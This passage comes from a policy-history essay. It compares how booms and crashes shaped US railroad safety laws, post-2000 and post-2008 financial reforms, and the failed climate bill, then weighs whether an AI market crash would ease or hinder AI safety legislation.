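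The companies said they lacked the money to comply. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* agrees that railroads in hard times could not afford to take the unequipped cars out of service, but Coffin rejected that explanation. Before the Act passed, the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad had told a Senate committee that his company would meet the bill's dates even without a law. Five years later, the company's officials said that only about half of its cars were ready and asked for five more years. The first name on the petition was the Chicago & Alton, which had paid an 8 percent dividend every year since 1888.

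Both accounts are partly right. Many railroads were bankrupt, and enforcing the Act on January 1, 1898 would have barred a large share of freight cars from interstate trade. But the commission gave prosperous companies the same two-year extension as bankrupt ones. The Act had no interim targets, so a company that had done little by 1897 was in a stronger position to ask for a delay than one that had nearly finished.

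On December 23, 1897, the commission gave two more years to the railroads that had petitioned and required them to report on their equipment every six months (Monthly Catalog, *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*). In December 1899 the railroads asked for another year. The commission gave them seven months (Monthly Catalog, *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*), and the Act took full effect on August 1, 1900. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2022) attributes the delay to Congress, but the commission issued both orders, so opponents of the law didn't need to win another vote.

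It is also unclear how much of the equipment railroads installed because of the law. Aldrich notes that the equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and that railroads had begun to install it after 1888. The Act probably sped up a change that was coming anyway and forced the companies that would have been last to make it. But the commission gave the railroads much less time than they asked for, and the share of equipment with couplers rose from 67 to 94 percent in the last two years.

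### What the delay cost

Coupling injuries per trainman fell by 29 percent between 1893 and 1894, when only about a quarter of the equipment had automatic couplers. Most of that drop must have been due to the depression, because fewer trains meant fewer cars to couple. The injury rate then rose for two years even as more cars got automatic couplers. Joining an automatic coupler to an old one still required a man to work a link and pin by hand, so the mixture of types may have been part of the reason.

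The large improvement came at the end, when injuries fell from 28.3 per thousand trainmen in 1899 to 11.4 in 1901, the first year in which the law was in force for almost the whole year.

That drop gives a rough estimate of how many deaths and injuries the extension caused. If coupling had been as safe from January 1898 to June 1900 as it was on average between 1901 and 1908, about 6,000 fewer trainmen would have been hurt and about 80 fewer would have died. If it had been as safe as in 1901 and 1902 alone, which were unusually safe years, about 140 fewer would have died. These figures leave out yard workers and others who coupled cars. In the year to June 1903, coupling killed 281 railroad employees, according to *Railway Accidents*, and McDonald counts only 211 trainmen among them.

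This harm came from missing the original date, and no order in December 1897 could have prevented all of it. The companies would have had to start earlier. By then, the commission could have kept the deadline only by stopping a great many trains.

At the 1899 hearing E. E. Clark, who led the conductors' union and later joined the commission, said it was hard to balance dollars against lost lives. According to *Ask Still Further Time on Their Safety*, a newspaper report, he also argued that many of the automatic couplers already in use were in bad repair and that nobody could compel the railroads to maintain them until the law took effect. The delay therefore let companies neglect equipment they had already bought.

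### Did receivers cut maintenance?

A railroad in receivership wasn't necessarily more dangerous than one struggling to avoid it. Receivers stopped paying interest to most bondholders, which freed cash for repairs. Courts also let them borrow on certificates that ranked ahead of the older bonds, so lenders would fund work on a bankrupt line. A solvent company with interest due in a few weeks had more reason to put off replacing a worn rail.

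The national figures can't answer this question because they combine bankrupt and solvent railroads. They do rule out a general surge in deaths. Trainmen died at a rate of 6.45 per thousand in 1895, well below the 1889 rate, and the rate had risen to 7.35 by 1901, when the railroads were prosperous again. But lighter traffic makes a poorly maintained railroad look safer than it is, since a weak bridge is less likely to fail under ten trains a day than under twenty.

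According to Williams-Searle, Aldrich concluded from the longer record that financially successful railroads were the real innovators in safety. This fits the poorer companies' resistance to the Act, although the Chicago & Alton's dividends show that companies with money did not always spend it on couplers. Economists have since tested the link between money and safety company by company.

### The commission loses its power over rates

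While the commission was granting extra time, the Supreme Court was taking away most of its original job. The 1887 Act let the commission rule that a rate was unreasonable, and the commission had also begun telling railroads what to charge instead. The Court remarked in 1896, in a case about freight to Social Circle, Georgia, that the Act didn't give the commission that power, and it ruled so in May 1897.

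If a railroad charged 50 cents where 40 was fair, for example, the commission could rule that 50 was too high, but the railroad could then charge 49 and the customer would have to start again. That November, in the Alabama Midland case, the Court also greatly weakened the rule against charging more for a short trip than for a longer one. Railroads could now do so wherever competition at the far end had forced down the price of the longer trip, which was the usual reason they did it.

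Appeals weakened the commission further. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *President Roosevelt's Railroad Policy* (1905) explains that railroads gave the commission only an outline of their case and saved the real defense for court. Judges then overturned its decisions on evidence it had never seen, and the railroads cited the reversals as proof that the commission was incompetent.

It is hard to blame the depression for any of this. The justices were interpreting a vague statute, and one of them, John Marshall Harlan, dissented because he read it the other way. The safety law survived better because Congress had written the requirements into the Act. The commission didn't have to decide what a safe coupler was or persuade a court that it had the power to require one. Congress did leave the deadline to the commission's judgment, and the commission extended it.

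### The laws of the recovery

Railroad business recovered strongly. Gross earnings rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906, and income after operating expenses rose from $605 million to $1,046 million. Congress passed one railroad law after another.

| Date | Law | Kind of regulation | State of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1903 | Second Safety Appliance Act | Safety | Growing fast |
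| June 1906 | Hepburn Act | Rates and disclosure | Record earnings |
| March 1907 | Hours of Service Act | Safety | Near the peak of the boom |
| April 1908 | Employers' Liability Act | Liability for injuries | Recession after the panic of October 1907 |
| April and May 1910 | Third Safety Appliance Act; Accident Reports Act | Safety | Recovering |
| February 1911 | Boiler Inspection Act | Safety | Recovered |

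The 1903 Act fixed weaknesses in the first one. On August 5, 1900, four days after the deadline finally passed, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson lost a hand while coupling an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but of types that would not lock together. An appeals court ruled in 1902 that the railroad had obeyed the law, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in December 1904. Before the reversal, in 1903, Congress extended the Act to all vehicles on interstate railroads. It also required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train and let the commission raise that share, which the commission did, to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

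Freight rates had been rising for several years when the Hepburn Act restored the power over rates that the commission had lost in 1897. After a complaint, the commission could now set a maximum rate, and the railroad had to obey unless a court stepped in. The Act also let the commission dictate how companies kept their accounts, but it contained nothing about accidents.

The Hours of Service Act barred train crews from working more than 16 hours in a row and required ten hours of rest afterward. Telegraph operators who directed trains from offices open day and night could work up to nine hours in 24. The railroads said the law would cost too much and would hurt customers at harvest time, when crews worked longest. Before the nine-hour rule took effect, the commission received 37 applications for more time to comply. The railroads said they couldn't find enough telegraph operators, whereas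 their excuse in 1897 had been a shortage of money.

In 1906 Congress passed a law to make railroads pay for workers' injuries, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it covered workers outside interstate commerce. Congress passed a narrower version that April, during a recession. The new law sharply limited the legal defenses that had kept accidents cheap for railroads, and Aldrich estimates that the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. The recession did not stop this law, but Congress was replacing one it had already passed in good times.

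The Accident Reports Act made railroads report accidents under oath and let the commission investigate the serious ones. It also kept the reports out of lawsuits, as Parliament had done in 1842. The commission's count of injured employees then rose from 95,671 in the year to June 1910 to 126,039 a year later, while deaths rose only from 3,382 to 3,602. Most of the increase in injuries probably came from cases that would have gone unreported before the act.

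### Why the laws came in good years

More people died on the railroads when the economy was strong. According to *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010), railroads killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others in 1907, when they were the country's largest cause of violent death. Employee deaths rose from 1,693 in 1897 to 3,606 in 1903 and 4,534 in 1907. After the panic of October 1907 cut traffic, employee deaths fell to 3,405 in a year, and passenger deaths fell from 610 to 381.

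This makes Coffin's evidence for the Act look weaker than he thought. He credited the Act with the drop in deaths to 1,693, but that was the count for a depression year, before most cars had the equipment. Coupling did become much safer, but trains were running more often and for longer hours, with many new men, and increases in other kinds of accidents more than offset the improvement. Richards, a railroad claim agent, complained in *Railroad Accidents* that accidents since 1898 had risen faster than earnings despite the new equipment, and he blamed the employees.

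The boom therefore provided both a reason for safety laws and the means to pay for them. Railroads could still say a rule would cost too much, but that argument was harder to make when they had a billion dollars of operating income. The trainmen's unions had also learned from the 1893 law that Congress would act, and after 1900 they asked for more laws, as Aldrich notes.

Prosperity alone doesn't explain the railroad laws. Reformers were pressing for rules in many industries, and Congress also passed food and drug regulation in 1906. President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for limits on railroad working hours in 1903, 1904 and 1905. This political pressure might have produced railroad laws even if traffic had been flat. Because the boom and the reform movement happened in the same years, their effects can't be cleanly separated.

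The laws also achieved less than their number suggests. Aldrich judges that most of the specific rules after 1900 helped only modestly, because they dealt with fairly minor risks, and that the new liability laws did far more. Congress left one of the biggest dangers alone. The commission had been asking since 1903 for a law requiring railroads to use block signals, which Britain made compulsory after Armagh, and in 1906 Congress told it to study them. A board studied them until 1912 and recommended making them mandatory, but the commission did not issue its first orders for automatic train control until 1922.

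Boiler inspection worked better, at least as measured by deaths. McDonald reports that boiler accidents killed 86 people in 1915 and 12 in 1935, though far fewer trains were running in 1935, another depression year.

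## The crashes of 2000 and 2008: what was regulated and what was not

Accidents explain the railway safety laws better than crashes do, and when a crash did lead to a law, the law was usually about prices or accounts. The American crashes of 2000 and 2008 are a modern test of that pattern. The first ended a technology boom, much as an earlier crash had ended the Railway Mania, and the second ended a housing boom and nearly brought down the banks. Congress passed a large finance law after each crash, but it failed to pass a major climate bill during the slump that followed the second.

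### 2002: fraud or falling prices?

The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and had fallen 78 percent by October 2002. Investors had put money into internet companies with hardly any revenue and telecom companies that were laying far more fiber-optic cable than anyone yet needed. Congress did little in response for almost two years. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for a general online privacy law in May 2000, but Congress didn't pass one during the crash or for many years afterward.

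Then Enron, an energy-trading company, admitted in the autumn of 2001 that it had overstated its earnings, and went bankrupt in December. House hearings began that month. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill on April 24, 2002, by 334 votes to 90, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005). On June 25 WorldCom, a large telecom company, admitted hiding $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate began debating a stricter bill on July 8 and passed it a week later with no votes against. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

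The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. Chief executives and chief financial officers had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and they could lose bonuses if misconduct led to a correction. Companies had to disclose more about off-balance-sheet deals, which Enron had used to hide debt, and could no longer lend money to their executives. Only independent directors could sit on the committee that oversaw the auditor. Auditors could no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, because the hope of winning consulting work gave them a reason to approve bad accounts. Under section 404, managers had to assess their internal controls, the routine checks that catch errors and theft, and the auditor had to report on that assessment.

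This was disclosure regulation, plus some rules on company management. None of it affected what telecom companies built or how internet companies treated their users.

The dates suggest that fraud mattered more than falling prices. By June 2001 the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value, yet 28 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, almost the same as a year earlier. By June 2002, after Enron, only 20 percent did, the lowest figure in more than a decade. But the S&P 500 had fallen much less than the Nasdaq by 2001. It then lost more than a third of its value in a year and reached its summer low on July 23, 2002, the day before House and Senate negotiators finished the bill. Romano quotes senators who gave the falling market as a reason to pass it. Enron was enough for the House to pass its mild version. By the time the Senate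 passed the strict one, WorldCom's fraud had also come to light, the market was plunging and an election was four months away, and it is hard to say which of these were necessary.

The number of frauds probably mattered too. George Hudson's frauds alone did not lead Britain to pass an accounting law, but hidden debts at several railways later did. In 2002, scandals at Adelphia, Global Crossing, Tyco and WorldCom followed Enron within months, so Congress could not easily blame the problem on one dishonest executive.

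Much of the Act came from proposals made before the scandals. Arthur Levitt, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) until 2001, had tried to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients, but members of both parties sided with the accountants. In 2002, Senate Democrats relied on Levitt and a former aide for much of their draft. Similarly, the Board of Trade already had its conditions for brakes ready when Parliament needed them after Armagh. But Congress also passed a campaign finance law that had stalled before Enron, although nobody alleged that political donations had anything to do with the company's collapse.

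### 2008 to 2010: one law for banks and one for trains

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and the panic became an economy-wide crash. Unemployment reached 10 percent a year later. President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) identifies the act's most important reforms. The Volcker rule limited banks' trading for their own profit. Institutions with more than $50 billion in assets came under stricter supervision, including stress tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would write rules for mortgages and credit cards, and regulators were to curb pay that rewarded reckless lending.

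Dodd-Frank also regulated rates by limiting the fees that large banks collect from shops for debit card payments. Its rules on bank risk are closer to safety regulation than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley, since they were meant to prevent a large-scale disaster, though a financial one.

One section of Dodd-Frank dealt with physical danger by requiring mining companies to report their safety violations to investors. Congress included it after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. A separate bill to strengthen the mine safety law failed in the House that December. So a fatal accident does not guarantee a safety law, even when Congress is actively regulating.

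Congress did pass a rail safety law during the 2008 financial panic. On September 12, three days before Lehman failed, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The House and the Senate had each already passed a rail safety bill. They agreed on a single version within three weeks, and Bush signed it on October 16. The law required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The system automatically stops a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. Most railroads were not going to meet the deadline, so Congress extended it by three years, and by up to two more in some cases.

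Much as with the nineteenth-century laws, drafts of the bill existed before the accident, and the industry got an extension because it was not ready. The financial panic didn't stop the bill, although Congress had done most of the work on it before the panic started.

### The climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act was not a response to an accident, but it still counts as safety regulation because its purpose was to prevent large-scale harm from burning fossil fuels. Its cap-and-trade system would have limited total greenhouse gas emissions from power plants, factories, refineries and other sources, and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill would also have required states to meet 20 percent of their electricity demand from renewable sources by 2020, though energy savings could count for part of that. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost at $80 to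 $111 a year per household, according to EESI (2009), an energy policy group. Supporters presented the bill partly as a jobs program, and Speaker Pelosi's office promised millions of new jobs in *American Clean Energy and Security Act Passes House* (2009).

The House passed the climate bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. Many of those Democrats came from farming districts or from Southern and Midwestern states that relied on coal power, as Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) reported. In July 2010, the month Dodd-Frank became law, the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing any version.

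The recession is an obvious possible cause. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010), published that same month, reports three tests of whether unemployment reduces concern about the environment.

The first test used weekly Google searches in each state from January 2004 to February 2010. Kahn and Kotchen compared each state with itself over time, after removing any change that affected every state in the same month. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its searches for "global warming" fell by about 0.05 standard deviations and its searches for "unemployment" rose by about 0.06. A five-point rise, roughly what the country went through, would lower searches for "global warming" by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The drop was larger in Democratic states. Taken literally, the estimates imply no effect in a state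 where John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, won about 41 percent of the 2004 presidential vote, and a rise in searches in more Republican states. The bill was short of votes from Republicans and coal-state Democrats, so any loss of interest may have been smallest in some of the places where the bill most needed votes.

The second test used two national surveys, one of 2,189 adults in October 2008 and one of 1,001 around the end of 2009. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state was associated with a 3.4-point drop in the share of people who thought global warming was happening. People in harder-hit states also wanted Congress to do less about it.

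For the third, Kahn and Kotchen used 22,983 answers from eleven monthly California surveys in 2008 and 2009 that asked people to name the most important issue facing the state. They estimated how the answers would change if a county's unemployment rate rose from about 8.8 percent to 12 percent.

| Most important issue | At 8.8% unemployment | At 12% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 33.1% | 36.0% |
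| Jobs | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| Education | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Immigration | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Health | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Environment | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The share choosing the environment halves, but it was tiny to begin with.

The two survey results are weaker than they look. When Kahn and Kotchen allowed for changes that affected everyone between one survey and the next, the effect of unemployment was no longer statistically significant in either. Average unemployment among respondents to the national surveys rose by 3.6 points between the two dates, so the estimate would attribute a 12-point fall in belief in global warming to unemployment. The Pew Research Center measured a 14-point fall over a similar period, which would leave little to be explained by other events in 2009, including the protests against the bill and the leak of climate scientists' emails that November. The Google result does allow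 for nationwide changes, but searches measure interest, and opponents of a climate law may also search for global warming. The journal version, *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), uses two sets of data instead of three.

The political scientist Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, doubts that the economy explains the climate bill's failure. The same Congress passed Obama's health reform in March 2010, in the same slump, although voters had become less concerned about health care too. The climate bill passed the House when unemployment was already 9.5 percent. It failed in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were expected to vote no, so the bill needed Republican votes, and Republicans were moving sharply to the right. Even John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, withdrew his support.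 Health reformers had also built a network of supporters across the country, while the climate campaign concentrated on bargaining with large companies in Washington.

Earlier votes support Skocpol's argument. The Senate rejected cap and trade by 55 to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005, when the economy was growing. The comparison with health reform is less convincing, because losing a job makes health insurance more valuable and a higher electricity bill harder to pay. Opponents of the climate bill warned constantly about jobs, and the slump may have made those warnings more persuasive. But the crisis also helped elect the large Democratic majorities that gave the bill a chance. The recession probably made a difficult vote harder, but the bill would probably have failed even without it.

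California had already passed a climate law in 2006. Opponents put a measure on the November 2010 ballot to suspend it until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent. Voters rejected the measure by more than three to two, when about one worker in eight was unemployed. In the 1890s, American railroads got extra time to install the couplers and brakes required by the Safety Appliance Act, but they never got the act repealed. A slump seems to threaten a safety bill more than a safety law already in force.

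### Why laws on finance follow crashes

Banner, a legal historian, covers 300 years of English and American rules on trading shares and bonds in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* He finds that crashes tended to prompt new rules, with exceptions in both directions, while new technology did not. Neither the telegraph nor the telephone led to a burst of regulation. Share prices in eighteenth-century England went through six long declines, and Parliament considered new rules during or just after five of them and at no other time. New York restricted trading after the crash of 1792, and Congress passed the federal securities laws after the crash of 1929. Banner thinks the public always suspects speculators of cheating, but too many people are making money in a rising market to want restrictions, and a crash removes that opposition.

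Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank both fit the trend of regulation following crashes, though Sarbanes-Oxley came more than two years after the Nasdaq's peak and only after frauds had been exposed. An Institute for New Economic Thinking analysis of 200 years of corporate scandals also finds that regulation follows scandals. Britain was an exception after 1847, when three bills to audit railway accounts failed despite a crash and a scandal. Banner's explanation also depends on investors turning against speculation once they lose money. Losing money on a company's shares gives nobody a new reason to worry about its product's dangers, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern in safety law.

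Booms may affect regulation as much as crashes do. Gerding's *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* argues that rules become weakest when people are taking the greatest risks. As prices rise, governments repeal rules, grant exemptions and enforce the law less. Companies also put more effort into finding loopholes, and they break more rules because the profit is immediate and the penalty seems distant.

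Much of this fits the two modern booms. In 1999 Congress repealed the rest of the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1933 law that had kept ordinary banks from underwriting securities. Levitt lost to the accountants in 2000, the year the Nasdaq peaked. The British government took away the railway board's power to advise on new lines in July 1845, at about the peak of that market. American railroad safety law instead grew stricter in the boom after 1900, perhaps because the railroads' growing death toll was public, while the harm from a financial boom stays hidden until it ends.

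### Whether crisis laws last, and whether they should

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012), a law professor at Columbia, calls the rise and fall of financial rules the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are numerous and poorly organized, so the finance industry usually gets its way. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organize them, and a strong law passes. Then the public loses interest and the industry regains its influence. Coffee adds that investors' usual allies may side with the industry on bank risk, because tighter rules can reduce lending and jobs.

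Dodd-Frank eroded quickly. A court struck down a rule on shareholders' rights in 2011, and in 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. By then regulators had drafted rules on bankers' pay but had not adopted any. By contrast, the securities laws of the 1930s and Glass-Steagall went about half a century without serious cuts. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains and that the public never quite understood the purpose of the rules that followed the 2008 crash. This history is a concern for anyone who hopes to model AI laws on either set.

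Sarbanes-Oxley has lasted longer, but it is being weakened too. Regulators soon relaxed the audit of internal controls for smaller companies, and in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed ones. In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that would exempt about 81 percent of the American companies it analyzed from that audit, according to a letter opposing them by Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami. *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in September the accounting board eased its standard for how audit firms check their own work.

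Some audit firms are resisting a plan to ease post-Enron rules. They stood to lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC approved it, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. The accountants who fought Levitt's rules now earn money from some of the later ones. This suggests an addition to Coffee's theory: a law lasts longer if it gives an organized group something to lose. The Safety Appliance Act had the support of such groups, including the trainmen's unions and some of the richer railroads, and Congress later strengthened it.

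Coffee found that the European Union was slower than Congress to pass reforms after 2008 and had done far less to undo them by 2018. No single party can win control of the whole EU. But the cycle also appeared in Canada, where enforcement of securities law rose after the crisis and then fell, according to research published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018).

Romano, of Yale, objects to the laws passed after the crises. The House debated its accounting bill for one day and the Senate debated its own for a week. The Senate added the ban on loans to executives without debate. Congress ignored existing research suggesting that independent audit committees and limits on auditors' consulting would do investors little good. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano also traces the costs of that law to the politics that produced it.

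Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that Sarbanes-Oxley was uneven but appeared to have improved how companies were run, though firm data on its costs did not yet exist. Coffee answers that the industry soon gets the flaws in such laws removed, and that investors seldom win outside a crisis. If so, waiting for a calmer time would usually mean passing no law.

The railway laws suggest that how quickly a law passes matters less than whether its requirements have been tested. Parliament passed the 1889 Act in under three months, but railways had already tested most of what it required in years of daily use. Sarbanes-Oxley also drew on old ideas, but Romano argues that the evidence for some of them was poor.

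### What seven crashes can show

The crashes of 2000 and 2008 and the railway crashes of 1837, 1847, 1866, 1873 and 1893 make only seven cases. Legislatures passed a national law to protect investors within three years of three of these crashes, those of 1866, 2000 and 2008. If they passed such a law in a third of all three-year periods, whether or not there had been a crash, we would expect one to follow two or three of the seven crashes by chance. The true rate is unknown because people who study crashes rarely count the laws passed in quiet years.

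The cases differ in more than their finances. The two modern ones involve the same legislature, eight years apart, and the second changed which party was in power. The frauds of 2002 came to light partly because falling prices made them harder to hide, so the effects of the fraud can't be fully separated from those of the crash.

The rail safety law of October 2008 shows that a financial panic does not always block safety legislation, and the failed audit bills of the 1840s show that a crash with a notorious fraudster does not always produce better accounts. Seven cases are too few to estimate how likely either outcome is after the next crash.

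## Would an AI crash make safety law easier or harder to pass?

A lasting fall in AI funding would probably make it easier to pass laws about how AI companies borrow and report their finances. Its effect on laws meant to stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe is much less clear. Some people see a crash as the best chance to restrain the industry, while others expect it to discredit everyone who has warned about powerful AI.

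### AI law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier labs to test their models for dangerous abilities. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a risky training run, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they were supposed to control,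 for instance by costing more than a small competitor can pay. Gabriel Kolko made a similar charge about the railroads and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

Some states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let it stop a model's release.

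The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose sales collapsed in a crash could escape most of the duties just as it ran short of money. But the largest labs' revenue is far above the threshold.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

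The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and require makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's power to fine companies that break these rules was set to begin in August 2026, as were the rules on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, largely because the technical standards were late.

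Laws already in force can survive a slump, as California's climate law did in 2010. SB 53 and the AI Act are more likely to be weakened by repeated deadline extensions, like those American railroads got for installing automatic couplers, than to be repealed.

### The hope that a crash would open a policy window

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) offers the fullest plan for what Congress should do after a crash. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, considers a crash plausible but not certain. J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and thinks the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. Bain, a consultancy, estimates $2 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $17 billion in revenue in 2025, and even OpenAI's current $50 billion is a small fraction of either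 estimate.

Ramzanali's main worry is that Congress will waste the chance for reform that a crash would create. After 2008 it wrote Dodd-Frank in a hurry. The largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis, and in 2023 the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators had not listed as a potential danger to the financial system. Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau exists partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed it in a journal article before the crisis. Many bigger ideas, such as banking at post offices, received attention only about five years after the crisis. Warren, now a senator, is making the same argument about AI. In April she told an event organized by Ramzanali's group that reformers needed to "lay the groundwork for future reform now", according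 to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

Ramzanali makes eight proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop financial engineering | Ban suppliers from buying stakes in their customers if that helped cause the crash; make companies disclose data center debt; end state and city subsidies | Mostly disclosure and finance |
| Prosecute fraud | Use existing criminal law, including prison sentences | Enforcement |
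| Public cloud | Let national laboratories and states buy bankrupt data centers cheaply | Public service |
| Public research | Pay for useful AI research that companies drop | Spending |
| Protect workers | Expand unemployment insurance, hire laid-off technology workers, limit surveillance at work | Labor |
| Separate AI from hardware | Bar companies that develop AI from owning data centers or chip businesses | Market structure |
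| Regulate digital utilities | Treat chips, cloud computing and large models as utilities under a new agency | Closest to rate regulation |
| Ban surveillance business models | End advertising, prices and wages based on tracking people | Privacy |

None of these is mainly a rule against catastrophic harm. Ramzanali acknowledges that AI could cause other crises, including a national security incident, but limits the plan to the consequences of over-investment. The new agency comes closest to a safety measure, because it could take on dangerous models later. The Interstate Commerce Commission began by regulating rates and got its main safety law six years later, but only because trainmen and their allies campaigned for a separate Act.

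The separation rule could even make safety harder to pay for. It would force Nvidia to sell its stakes in AI labs and bar Amazon and Alphabet from owning both a cloud business and a large stake in Anthropic. A failure at one company would then do less damage to the others, but a struggling lab would lose some of its richest potential backers.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, published two reports in 2026. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer argues that the government should let failing AI companies fail, spend its money on workers and retirees, and then fix the lending and accounting practices that fed the boom. He would also require large private companies to publish the same information as listed ones. *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform, explains how an AI crash could grow into a financial crisis.

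In his essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Scherer calls fears of extinction and mass job losses speculative and thinks they help the industry, because people who voice them concede that its technology is about to transform the world. Part of the essay now looks out of date. Scherer says AI agents often repeat and amplify errors and cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down, but researchers at Anthropic said in November 2026 that its Claude models were speeding up the development of their successors. Scherer's forecast of a crash could still come true if AI is useful, because many data centers rely on loans that come due within a few years, and AI only has to pay off more slowly than lenders expect.

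Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who does worry about extinction, argued in 2024 that when funding dries up and the press turns on AI companies, their executives will be distracted and lose political influence. For a short time, their opponents could win restrictions that would normally fail, such as limits on computing power, rules against copying data from the web, protections for workers, and liability for harmful products. Artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and people fighting deepfakes would all have reasons to support them.

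Ellen conceded that rules aimed specifically at artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly anything a person can) would become harder to pass, because the public would stop believing in it. This didn't worry Ellen much, since the other restrictions would still make it harder to build.

In 2024 Ellen expected the AI market to crash within a few years. Ellen then thought a crash less likely because of the incoming Trump administration's ties to technology investors, but later went back to a chance of 80 percent or more. In the 2025 post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen wrote that the bubble was most likely to pop by 2027. The post is also more critical of the AI safety movement. Ellen thought people who had joined labs and governments would be in a weak position after a crash, and wanted donors to fund a separate protest movement instead.

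One reader of the post objected that a crash would newly outrage only investors, who are used to losing money. Ellen replied that artists, privacy campaigners, some Christians and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry, and that a crash would bring their complaints to the surface. In the November elections, voters in many places backed limits on data centers, which suggests Ellen was right about the anger but also shows that it didn't need a crash to surface.

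### The fear that a crash would discredit the warnings

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, worried that a crash in AI shares would make new policy harder to pass for some years because the subject would seem less urgent. He thought people who had been warning loudly about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. Todd noted that option prices implied roughly a 15 percent chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year. Nvidia's shares nearly halved in the autumn of 2026.

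Todd didn't think this reaction would be rational. A 50 percent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to Todd's own estimate of when AI would transform the world, but it wouldn't much change how many resources safety deserved. Todd was forecasting how people would react to a story of boom and bust, and Kahn and Kotchen's work on unemployment and interest in global warming gives that forecast modest support.

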